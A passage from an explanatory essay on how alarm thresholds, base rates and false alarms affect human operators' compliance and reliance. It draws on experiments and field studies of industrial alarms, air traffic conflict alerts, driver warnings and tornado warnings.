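Swets and colleagues give a more general formula, which dates from 1954 and also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The simpler one is enough to show why a designer might choose an alarm that is usually wrong. Take the alarm with a d′ of 4.65 again, with one problem in 1,000 cases, and suppose that each false alarm wastes $100 of someone's time:

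| Cost of a miss | Best threshold (L) | Problems caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | 10 | 97% | 0.24% | 29% |
| $100,000 | 1 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| $10 million | 0.01 | 99.95% | 9% | 1% |

When a miss costs $10 million, the alarm should go off even for some readings that are almost 100 times more likely to come from an intact pipe than from a leaking one. Compared with the threshold in the middle row, this lenient threshold catches nearly 10 more problems per million cases and gives about 80,000 more false alarms. Those false alarms waste about $8 million of time, but catching the extra problems prevents about $95 million of damage.

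Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who ignore the base rate. Some designers surely do, but most alarms are false even with the thresholds in the table, which fully account for the base rate. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should want the alarm to sound whenever the chance of a problem is above about 1 in 1,000.

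Ignoring the base rate does make things worse. If the system in the middle row becomes ten times more reliable, the best threshold rises from 1 to 10, and about 1 alarm in 26 is then true. If nobody adjusts the threshold, 1 in 102 is true. A designer could raise the threshold until half of the alarms were true, but the alarm would then miss about 19% of problems instead of 1%.

Commercial pressures also favor lenient thresholds. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and manufacturers accepted this. A manufacturer can meet such a specification with mediocre sensors by lowering the threshold. The buyer may not realize how much disruption the false alarms will cause. A single aircraft that circles before landing because of a wind-shear warning can put extra strain on a busy airport's controllers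 for several hours.

To use the formula, someone must also assign a number to the harm of a miss, which is uncomfortable when lives are at stake. Without an agreed threshold, people may choose very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks with standard equipment. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Differing thresholds weren't the only problem, because the technicians' accuracy also varied a great deal from base to base.

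Designers face a similar choice about how early a warning should come. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, Jones points out that an earlier warning gives a driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have misidentified a hazard, or the hazard may disappear before the car reaches it. Aircraft warnings have the same problem, because an earlier warning depends on a longer prediction of flight paths, which pilots may still change.

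### When a person has to answer the alarm

In practice, a person usually has to investigate an alarm, and the outcome depends on how much time they have and what else they can see. The formula leaves out this step and counts a true alarm as a solved problem.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed the operator and the alarm as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly coincide. They noted that designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. In their model, that threshold was not best for the alarm and operator together. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the operator monitored the process, and they recommended setting the alarm with the operator's workload in mind.

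The figures in the last table can illustrate why. Suppose that the operator has time to investigate 20,000 alarms in every million cases and always recognizes a real problem on looking. The middle threshold produces about 11,000 alarms, so the operator investigates them all and finds 990 of the 1,000 problems. The most lenient threshold detects nearly every problem but produces about 92,000 alarms, so an operator who picks alarms to investigate at random finds only about 218 problems. In this example, only time limits how many alarms the operator investigates. An operator who has also learned to doubt the alarms might investigate even fewer.

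The best threshold for the pair isn't always stricter, however. If the operator can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, each one does little harm and the designer can accept more of them. The best threshold also depends on the operator's own checking. An operator who would catch half of the problems that the alarm misses halves the expected harm from a miss, and so doubles the best threshold. If that operator stops checking because the system seems so reliable, the best threshold falls again. By this reasoning, designers have a good reason to set a lower threshold when operators are inattentive, even though more of the alarms will then be false.

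One experiment suggests that a fairly lenient threshold can help. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), had student pilots do a tracking task while an imperfect alerting system monitored traffic for conflicts. When the system gave four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each, the pilots complied with it less but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. But in each condition with a simple on-off alert, 46 of the 80 aircraft posed real conflicts, so even with the lenient threshold, 42 of the 58 alarms were true. The result is good evidence that a miss can be worse than a false alarm, but it offers little evidence about an alarm that is right once in 100 times.

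### Rare events, poor sensors and correct alarms nobody needs

Operators may complain about false alarms because real problems are rare, because the sensors are poor, or because the alarms are correct but call for no action. Comparing two alarms separates the effect of rarity from that of poor sensors. One is the alarm from the first table, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The other has a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, the same as Wickens and Colcombe's alert at its stricter threshold. The table shows the share of each device's alarms that would be true.

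| | Half of cases are problems | One case in 1,000 is a problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good alarm (99% and 1%) | 99% | 9% |
| Poor alarm (78% and 29%) | 73% | 0.3% |

The rarity of failures matters more here than the quality of the alarm. The poor alarm is right nearly three-quarters of the time when problems are common, while the good one is usually wrong when they are rare. Better sensors still make an alarm about 34 times more likely to be true in the right-hand column. An engineer who knows only that most alarms are false can't tell whether rarity or a poor sensor is the main cause without also measuring the false-alarm rate.

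Neither number measures how many correct alarms are useless. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary ones. False alarms are set off by sensor noise or a malfunction and seem random to the driver. An unnecessary alarm sounds in a situation the designer considered hazardous, and the driver can see what caused it but doesn't need the help. This is close to the nuisance alarm described earlier, although Lees and Lee use "nuisance alarm" for one the designer never intended, such as a warning about a roadside object on a curve.

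In one field test, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms, so about 270 of the roughly 490 warnings were not false. The drivers are unlikely to have come close to crashing 270 times in that distance, so many of these warnings were probably about a real car ahead that the driver was already watching. A better radar would not have prevented those warnings, because the radar had correctly detected the car.

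## How false alarms change the response to later alarms

Operators whose alarms are mostly false repeatedly find that nothing is wrong. There are at least four explanations for why they might then respond less to the next alarm, and these lead to different predictions.

The simplest explanation is habituation, in which people and other animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. If habituation is the only cause, the number of alarms should matter more than the share that are true, and a new sound should restore the response.

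Breznitz explained the weaker response to later alarms as a loss of credibility, or learned distrust. If that is right, people should report trusting the alarm less as well as respond to it less. A false alarm with an obvious cause should also damage trust less than one that seems random.

People may also discount alarms deliberately, by working out whether a response is worthwhile. Suppose that responding to a false alarm costs R and ignoring a true one costs M. Someone who can't check the alarm should respond if

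PPV > R / (R + M).

If ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, responding makes sense only when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, is above 50%. If ignoring a true alarm is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone who reasons this way and can't tell one alarm from another should respond to all of them or to none.

Finally, people may respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is usually a poor policy. If 30% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 30% of them, 58% of the decisions will be right (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% if the person ignored every alarm. But the person would then miss every real problem, including the 30% that matching would catch.

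Deliberately discounting alarms is harder to defend when the threshold is right, because the alarm then sounds only when a response is worthwhile. An operator with the same stakes as the designer should respond every time, even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. So operators have a good reason to ignore alarms only if the threshold is badly set or their stakes differ from the designer's. Different stakes are easy to imagine, since the operator loses the time each response takes, while the company or the public suffers most of the damage from a miss.

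### Matching, or a mixture of people

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task interrupted by cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. The participants who responded to all of the alarms or none said that this let them keep the most attention on their main task.

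*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that Getty and colleagues found people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and slowly when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. Students played the operator of a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light to signal a good container and a red light to signal a faulty one. The student had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

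The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from about 5% to 82% to create five conditions, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Students learned about their alarm through 100 practice trials with feedback, and the researchers then told them its exact record. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding to an alarm was worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms were true.

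In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Individual students did not show the probability matching that the averages suggested in the conditions with fewer true alarms. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all of them. The average therefore does not predict how a single operator on duty in a control room will respond.

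Even the 16 students who mixed their responses didn't closely match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. When 30% of alarms were true, they responded to 47%, and when half were true, they responded to 66%. In the 30% condition, responding to a random 47% of alarms would be the right decision about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore all the alarms and settled on a compromise. Students with poor alarms also completed more arithmetic than those with good ones, so ignoring alarms had a further benefit.

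In this experiment, students obeyed the more frequent alarm and ignored most of the rarer one, which is the opposite of what habituation alone predicts. The alarm went off for about 73 containers in 100 when 90% of alarms were true, and for about 42 in 100 when 10% were. Habituation could still matter over months of night shifts, since the experiment's two main blocks lasted only about 26 minutes.

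It isn't clear why all-or-nothing responses were so much more common here than in the 1995 experiment. One clue comes from Bliss's 2003 review of his own experiments. When participants could check whether an alarm was true, 0% to 12% of them responded in an all-or-nothing way, compared with up to 52% when they could not check.

### When people can check

In the second of the four experiments, 80 other students did the same task, but before deciding they could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Checking the picture took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do any arithmetic.

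Manzey and colleagues found that checking was students' most common response to alarms in every condition except the one where 90% of alarms were true. They had expected students to check most often when half of the alarms were true, and to keep ignoring alarms that were nearly always false. But students checked almost all of the alarms even when nine checks in ten found nothing wrong. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody ignored 90% of alarms, and in the second half only two of the 32 students whose alarms were most often false ignored more than half.

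Students judged 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, but only 82% when 70% were true, because they often accepted the more reliable alarms without checking them. Obeying an alarm that is right 90% of the time carries the same risk of error as ignoring one that is wrong 90% of the time. Students were much more willing to take the risk of obeying, although they lost two points for either error. They may have thought a faulty product was worse than a needless repair, or that it was worse to be wrong after ignoring a warning.

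Manzey and colleagues describe the students with the worst alarms as "over-checking", but the experiment's scoring suggests that their checking was only slightly wasteful. In the conditions where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per block than students who could not, and so lost about 21 points. When 10% of the alarms were true, ignoring every alarm would have let through about four faulty containers and lost about 17 points. When 30% were true, checking saved about 56 points, while the loss from completing fewer orders was similar. These figures are rough because they compare different groups of students.

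The other two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking harder. One required a second reading, so a full check took about 14 seconds. The other kept the eight-second check but added a third task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order.

| Could students check? | Other tasks | Most common response when 10% of alarms were true | Most common response when 70% were true |
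|---|---:|---|---|
| No | 1 | Ignore | Obey |
| Yes, in about 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Check |
| Yes, in about 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Check |
| Yes, in about 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Obey |

Students checked slightly less often when checking took longer, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. When students had an extra task, the cry-wolf effect returned for the alarm that was most often false, and three of the 12 students who had that alarm ignored more than 90% of its warnings. When 30% of alarms were true, even students with the extra task mostly checked. Bliss and Dunn had also found in 2000 that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect.

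The main weakness of these experiments is that the check was unusually fast and conclusive. A picture showed in eight seconds whether an alarm was real, and the pipeline controllers at Huntington Beach had nothing like it. The experiments show that easy checks can prevent people from ignoring alarms, but they provide much less evidence about checks that are slow and give uncertain results.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

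Air traffic control seems a likely place to find the cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close, and many of these alerts are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of conflict alerts in en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal control, which handles aircraft near airports. The estimates depended partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so a real conflict that a controller ignored might have counted as a nuisance.

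In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts in en route control to determine which alerts were true and how controllers had responded. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centers. If false alerts had made controllers distrust the system, controllers at the centers with the most false alerts should have responded more slowly to true ones or left more of them unanswered.

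Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic control centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by the same team on nearly the same number of alerts, adds that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common. The team concluded that the alerting software needed no substantial change to reduce false alerts.

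The likely reason is that controllers were already watching the traffic. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The alert backed up their own monitoring, and they could judge it by looking at the screen. This fits the experiments in which students could check the alarms, and it is better evidence in one respect because the controllers were professionals doing their jobs.

These findings call for some caution because the conference paper covers five facilities, a small number for comparing false-alert rates, and more than half of the alerts were true, a much better record than many alarms have. Also, when a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers depended more on the system to alert them but complied with it less. Controllers most need alerts for these conflicts, even though they are the hardest alerts to check.

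Conflict alerts elsewhere can be false much more often. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The paper warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts when false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. That seems plausible. A center where fewer than 1% of alerts are true would be a much harder test of Wickens and colleagues' conclusion.

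### Alarms with an understandable cause

In the experiment by Lees and Lee, two groups of drivers received the same share of useful alarms, but only one group could see why the alarms sounded. The researchers put 64 people in a driving simulator for about 27 minutes. Each person faced five dangerous events and 12 harmless ones, such as a car that edged into the lane at an intersection and stopped.

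One group received no warnings, and another received warnings only of the five dangers. The other two groups received those five warnings and 12 more, so 5 of their 17 warnings (29%) signaled a real danger. In one of these groups, the extra warnings came with the harmless events, so they were unnecessary but understandable. In the other, they came 100 meters before or after those events and seemed random.

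When dangers developed gradually, drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had experienced false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers without any warnings. These two groups should have behaved alike if the PPV were all that mattered. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with accurate alarms and 2.5 with false ones.

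Learned distrust explains these results better than habituation or probability matching, because both groups heard the same number of alarms with the same share of useful ones. But drivers with unnecessary alarms may have learned to be wary of the cars in the harmless events rather than to trust the alarm. They had braked at 82% of those events, and the gradual dangers were more serious versions of them, so the car that had stopped at the intersection now pulled out.

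Even after false alarms, the system helped distracted drivers, who released the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers without warnings. In the final event, when a parked car pulled out suddenly, the type of warning made no significant difference. Twelve false alarms in 27 minutes is far more than drivers normally experience. Lees and Lee warn that unnecessary alarms may annoy people over a longer period, in which case the advantage of an understandable alarm might fade.

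Weibull and colleagues tested the effect of a single false alarm. Eighty drivers on a simulated highway received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. One alert was false. Some drivers received the false alert first, and others second.

Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds. Drivers who had already received a false alert delayed it by 8.5 seconds when they received their first true alert. By the third alert, everyone had experienced one true alert and one false one, and the delays were nearly the same (3.6 and 4.0 seconds).

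Someone who simply kept count of true and false alerts might behave in much the same way. A standard rule for estimating a probability from very little evidence is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives an estimated PPV of 1 in 3 after one false alert, and 1 in 2 after one true and one false alert in either order. The experiment doesn't show that drivers calculate anything like this, but it suggests that a bad first impression can be fairly easy to correct. The researchers removed eight of 160 measurements as outliers, and some of these may have come from drivers who were especially slow to move over.

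Song and Wolfe (2026) got a more discouraging result in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* Drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. Warning beeps made them faster, even when the beeps began a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared.

In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and the 48 drivers had to decide whether there was one before saying where it was. For one group 80% of the beeps were true, and for the other 50% were. When there was a hazard, the beeps had no significant effect on speed or accuracy in either group. The accuracy results were about 19 times as likely if the beeps made no difference as if they did, and the speed results about 12 times as likely.

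The second experiment also made hazards less common and changed the task, so the false alarms alone may not explain its results. The result for the 80% group is also hard to reconcile with the chemical-plant experiment, where students who had no way to check the alarms obeyed nearly every alarm that was right at least 70% of the time. One important difference is that the drivers could see the hazards for themselves. Their only task was to look for hazards, and they located more than 90% correctly, so a beep at the moment a hazard appeared could add little. A distracted driver might have benefited more.

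Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms before ignoring a system. Their participants experienced at least 20 false alarms in a session, while some earlier studies that found no loss of compliance used eight or fewer. Such a response would be closer to habituation than to a judgment about the share of alarms that are true (PPV). A direct test would vary the number of false alarms while keeping PPV the same.

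### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, and ignoring one can be fatal. About three-quarters of those issued by the US National Weather Service are false alarms, meaning nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warning period.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other measured factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect appeared with ratios calculated for smaller or larger areas and over shorter or longer periods. Simmons and Sutter estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

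This is probably the strongest evidence that false alarms have serious consequences outside the laboratory, but it is indirect. Casualty records don't show who heard a warning or took shelter. Areas with many false warnings may also differ in other ways that affect how many people die.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring behavior by asking residents, within a month of each storm, what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. But the county's actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. This is puzzling, because it is hard to distrust warnings for being false without noticing that they are false. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say how common they are, or the ratio may reflect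 some other difference between counties.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no evidence that false tornado warnings made people less likely to respond to later ones. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Perhaps people who take tornadoes seriously also notice more of the warnings, although the surveys can't establish that.

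This is not strong evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because the surveys mostly compared people whose warnings were usually false with people whose warnings were always false. On average, about 87% of warnings in respondents' counties were false, and for about 30% of respondents, every warning in their county over five years had been false. If trust falls mainly when the share of false alarms rises from, say, 20% to 70%, these surveys would not have detected it.

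Other results are just as mixed. Trainor and colleagues report that earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect of false alarms. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. They also cite Ripberger and colleagues, who found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the weather service, and with it people's stated intention to respond in future.

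Residents and forecasters count false alarms differently, which is part of the difficulty. The weather service doesn't announce that a warning was false, and Trainor and colleagues found that people define a false alarm in very different ways. A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, although it may pass miles from most of the people who took shelter. For any one household, far fewer than one in four warnings are followed by a tornado close to home. The official ratio is therefore a poor measure of the experience that is supposed to make people distrust warnings.

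### When people stop responding

Many of these results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the harm of a miss. Suppose that checking an alarm costs C, that ignoring a true one costs M, and that a check always gives the right answer. Checking is then better than ignoring the alarm if

PPV > C / M.

If checking an alarm on a quiet shift takes $5 of an operator's time and missing a real problem costs $10,000, the operator should check as long as more than 1 alarm in 2,000 is true. On a busy shift, the same check might delay other work and cost $500, so it would be worthwhile only if more than 1 alarm in 20 were true. If 1 alarm in 100 is true, the operator should therefore check on a quiet shift but not on a busy one. If checks reveal only half of the real problems, both thresholds double, so operators also have less reason to check alarms when the system is opaque.

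Checking an alarm takes almost no effort when its cause is visible. A driver can glance at the car that set off a warning, and a controller can often see two aircraft converging. Seeing the cause also gives the driver a reason to keep believing the alarm, which may be why unnecessary alarms did so little damage in Lees and Lee's experiment.

The formula can't explain why some students responded to a random selection of alarms, or why adding six seconds to a check made so little difference. People also seem to feel some obligation to respond to an alarm, which may keep them from ignoring too many.

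By this reasoning, the cry-wolf effect should be strongest when a busy operator supervises a reliable but opaque system, because few of the alarms are true and each takes a long time to check. Researchers have hardly tested that combination. None of the experiments described here used an alarm that was right less than 10% of the time, and the clearest evidence that workload brings the effect back comes from groups of only 12 students. The air traffic controllers, who showed no sign of the effect, could usually see the problem for themselves on their screens.

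## How weak monitoring and ignored alarms combine

An operator can catch a failure by acting on the alarm or by noticing the failure unaided. Suppose that the alarm sounds for a share H of failures and that the operator acts on a share C of those alarms. The alarm then leads the operator to the failure with probability HC. In the other cases, the operator may still notice the failure unaided, with probability M. The overall chance of catching a failure is therefore

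HC + (1 − HC)M.

This formula assumes independence, meaning that the operator's chance of noticing a failure unaided is the same whether or not the alarm has done its job. Here are the results for an alarm that detects 95% of failures, with invented values for the operator:

| Operator | C | M | Failures caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Believes the alarm and watches the system | 0.95 | 0.5 | 95% |
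| Believes the alarm but rarely watches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Doubts the alarm but watches | 0.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Doubts the alarm and rarely watches | 0.3 | 0.05 | 32% |

Weak monitoring alone lowers the share of failures caught by about 4 percentage points, and doubt alone lowers it by 31. Together they lower it by 63 points, compared with 35 if their separate effects simply added up. The extra loss equals H times the drop in C times the drop in M, or 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.28. It occurs because watching the system and believing the alarm back each other up. An operator who believes the alarm can almost stop watching with little effect on the results, so a manager who looks only at the results may not notice that monitoring is no longer an effective backup.

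Operators who disbelieve an alarm can't easily make up for it by monitoring more closely. With C at 0.3, doubling M from 0.05 to 0.10 would raise the total only from 32% to 36%. Bringing the total back to 95% would require an M of about 0.93, and an operator who noticed that many failures unaided would hardly need an alarm.

The independence assumption is probably too optimistic. Suppose that on half of all shifts the operator is too busy to act on any alarm or notice any failure. On the other shifts, the operator acts on 60% of alarms and notices every failure. C and M then average 0.3 and 0.5, as in the third row, but the operator catches only 50% of failures instead of 64%. Faults that are hard for both sensors and people to detect have a similar effect. But an alarm the operator doesn't believe may still prompt a glance at the right gauge.

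### Do people who distrust an alarm watch more closely?

The last row of the table would be too pessimistic if people who doubted an alarm watched the system more closely. Under Meyer's theory, they have no reason to do so if the alarm is often false but rarely misses a failure, because they can still trust its silence. The experiment with blurred digits suggested that false alarms can reduce trust in that silence too, since students whose red cue was often wrong also stopped trusting the green one.

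*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the theory with 32 undergraduates. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, and this failure happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off falsely 32 times, so 56% of its alarms were true. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

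Even before any alarm or failure, the students with false alarms had an average tracking error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. Dixon and colleagues inferred that these students were watching the gauge when they could safely have ignored it until the alarm sounded, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures still responded to true alarms in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as those with a perfect alarm, while students with false alarms took 1.7 seconds.

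Another possible explanation for the extra watching is that students in the false-alarm group expected an alarm and sensibly read the gauge in advance. Their alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that these students took more time to decide, not less. The experiment also can't show whether the extra watching would have caught failures that the alarm missed, because this group's alarm never missed one.

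These students did not ignore many alarms either. They responded to 93% of the true ones, and their accuracy suffered mainly because they also accepted 35% of the false ones. The false alarms made them slower and more confused.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to measure monitoring more directly. 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched its camera image for camouflaged objects and monitored gauges for ten system failures. Again, one group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

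| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time spent looking at gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Failures detected in quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time in busy periods | 11 s | 5 s | 23 s | 15 s |

Pilots with false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm, and almost as much as those with no alarm. Distrust seemed to make them more watchful, but the evidence for this comes only from quiet periods, when every group caught every failure. In busy periods, pilots with false alarms caught fewer than half of the failures, while pilots with no alarm caught 92%. Pilots with false alarms took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with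 a perfect alarm, and also took longer to decide whether the alarm was true. A failure counted as missed after 30 seconds.

This is fairly good evidence that extra watching doesn't make up for a distrusted alarm when people are busy. But each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot experienced few failures. The timings are also hard to reconcile. In busy periods, pilots without an alarm reportedly took 19 seconds on average to look at the gauges after a failure, yet responded to such failures in 11 seconds.

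In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, a more lenient traffic alert helped student pilots. They compared two groups of 12. By one measure, pilots whose on-off alert gave more false alarms and fewer misses trusted it more, both when it gave an alert and when it didn't. They responded faster to its true alerts and took longer to notice the conflicts it missed. They were also better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the other group), and their tracking error was about 11% lower.

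Those results show no sign of extra vigilance. However, the alert's d′ was only slightly higher in the lenient condition (1.54 versus 1.33), so it can't account for the pilots' large improvement. Wickens and Colcombe suggested that slower responses gave conflicts time to become clearer, but acknowledged that much of the improvement remained unexplained. The two groups were also in separate experiments, so one may simply have been better at the task.

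### Why the experiments disagree

Other studies have not settled whether compliance and reliance are independent. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a flight task and an imperfect signaling system. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. But trust seemed to explain only the effect of false alarms, and Chancey and Handley concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

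*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 doctoral dissertation, also supports the view that compliance and reliance are independent. In an experiment with 125 people, participants adjusted their responses to alarms according to the share of alarms that were true (PPV), and their responses to silence according to the share of silences that were correct (NPV). In contrast, Stephen Rice found in 2009 that false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance when people searched aerial photographs for weapons, although false alarms had a larger effect on compliance and misses had a larger effect on reliance, as the theory predicts.

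Schuler's dissertation also includes a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people worked with imperfect automation while doing another task. People checked alarms less often when more of them were true, and checked during silence less often when more of the silences were correct. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the analysis didn't test whether false alarms make people check more during silence. Only two of the studies measured checking during silence.

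One possible reason for the disagreement is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm interrupts people, and they often discover at once that it was wrong, but they may never notice a miss. False alarms may therefore make a device seem bad overall. In support of this, Rice and Jason McCarley found in 2011 that false alarms affected reliance less when the system did not present them as explicit messages. But false alarms still reduced reliance in the blurred-digit experiment, where the cues and feedback made misses just as visible. Perhaps people worry more about overlooking something than about acting unnecessarily, so when they doubt a device, they doubt its all-clear first.

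Workload probably matters too, because people can watch a gauge more closely only if they have spare attention or take it from another task. The students in Dixon's study took it from the tracking task. In the drone simulation, pilots protected their main task of flying to the targets, which may have left them little attention for the gauges when they were busy.

Failures occurred in half of Dixon's trials but are rare in very reliable systems, and this is the most important difference for overreliance. When failures are rare, an alarm's silence is nearly always right, however many false alarms it gives. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people relied on silence without checking roughly 25% less when the share of silences that were correct (the NPV) fell from 98% to 93%. The experiment varied this share by changing how common faults were. With rarer faults,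 more of the silences were correct but more of the alarms were false, so people trusted silence more when alarms were more often false. If this also holds when failures are extremely rare, false alarms will do little to make operators watch the system again.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses because false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and left people worse at detecting failures. Wickens and Colcombe recommended a lenient alarm threshold, which produces more false alarms. Gérard and Manzey's results suggest that people react more strongly to misses, since a 5-point fall in negative predictive value (NPV) reduced reliance about as much as a 20-point fall in positive predictive value (PPV) reduced compliance.

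These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. Dixon and colleagues compared 32 false alarms with 32 misses, but designers of alarms for rare failures can't trade misses for false alarms one for one. In the earlier example with one problem in 1,000 cases, the most lenient threshold produced thousands of extra false alarms for each extra problem it caught.

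Under the formula for combining alarm and operator, a more lenient threshold helps only if it raises HC, the alarm's hit rate times the operator's compliance, assuming the operator's own monitoring stays the same. Wickens and Colcombe used a lenient alert that caught 42 of 46 conflicts and a stricter one that caught 36. The share of true alerts that pilots acted on could therefore have fallen by up to 14% before the lenient version became worse. In the earlier example, the most lenient threshold raised the alarm's hit rate only from 99% to 99.95%, so a fall of about 1% in the operator's compliance would cancel the gain.

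A few more false alarms may be worth accepting when an alarm misses many failures, but they are harder to justify when it already catches nearly all of them. Wickens and Colcombe also advised caution in applying their results to systems with much rarer events, where false alarms might have a stronger effect.

### When distrust spreads

Distrust of an alarm might spread to the system it monitors. The operator could then watch the system more closely, which would raise M, or could switch off automation that works well.

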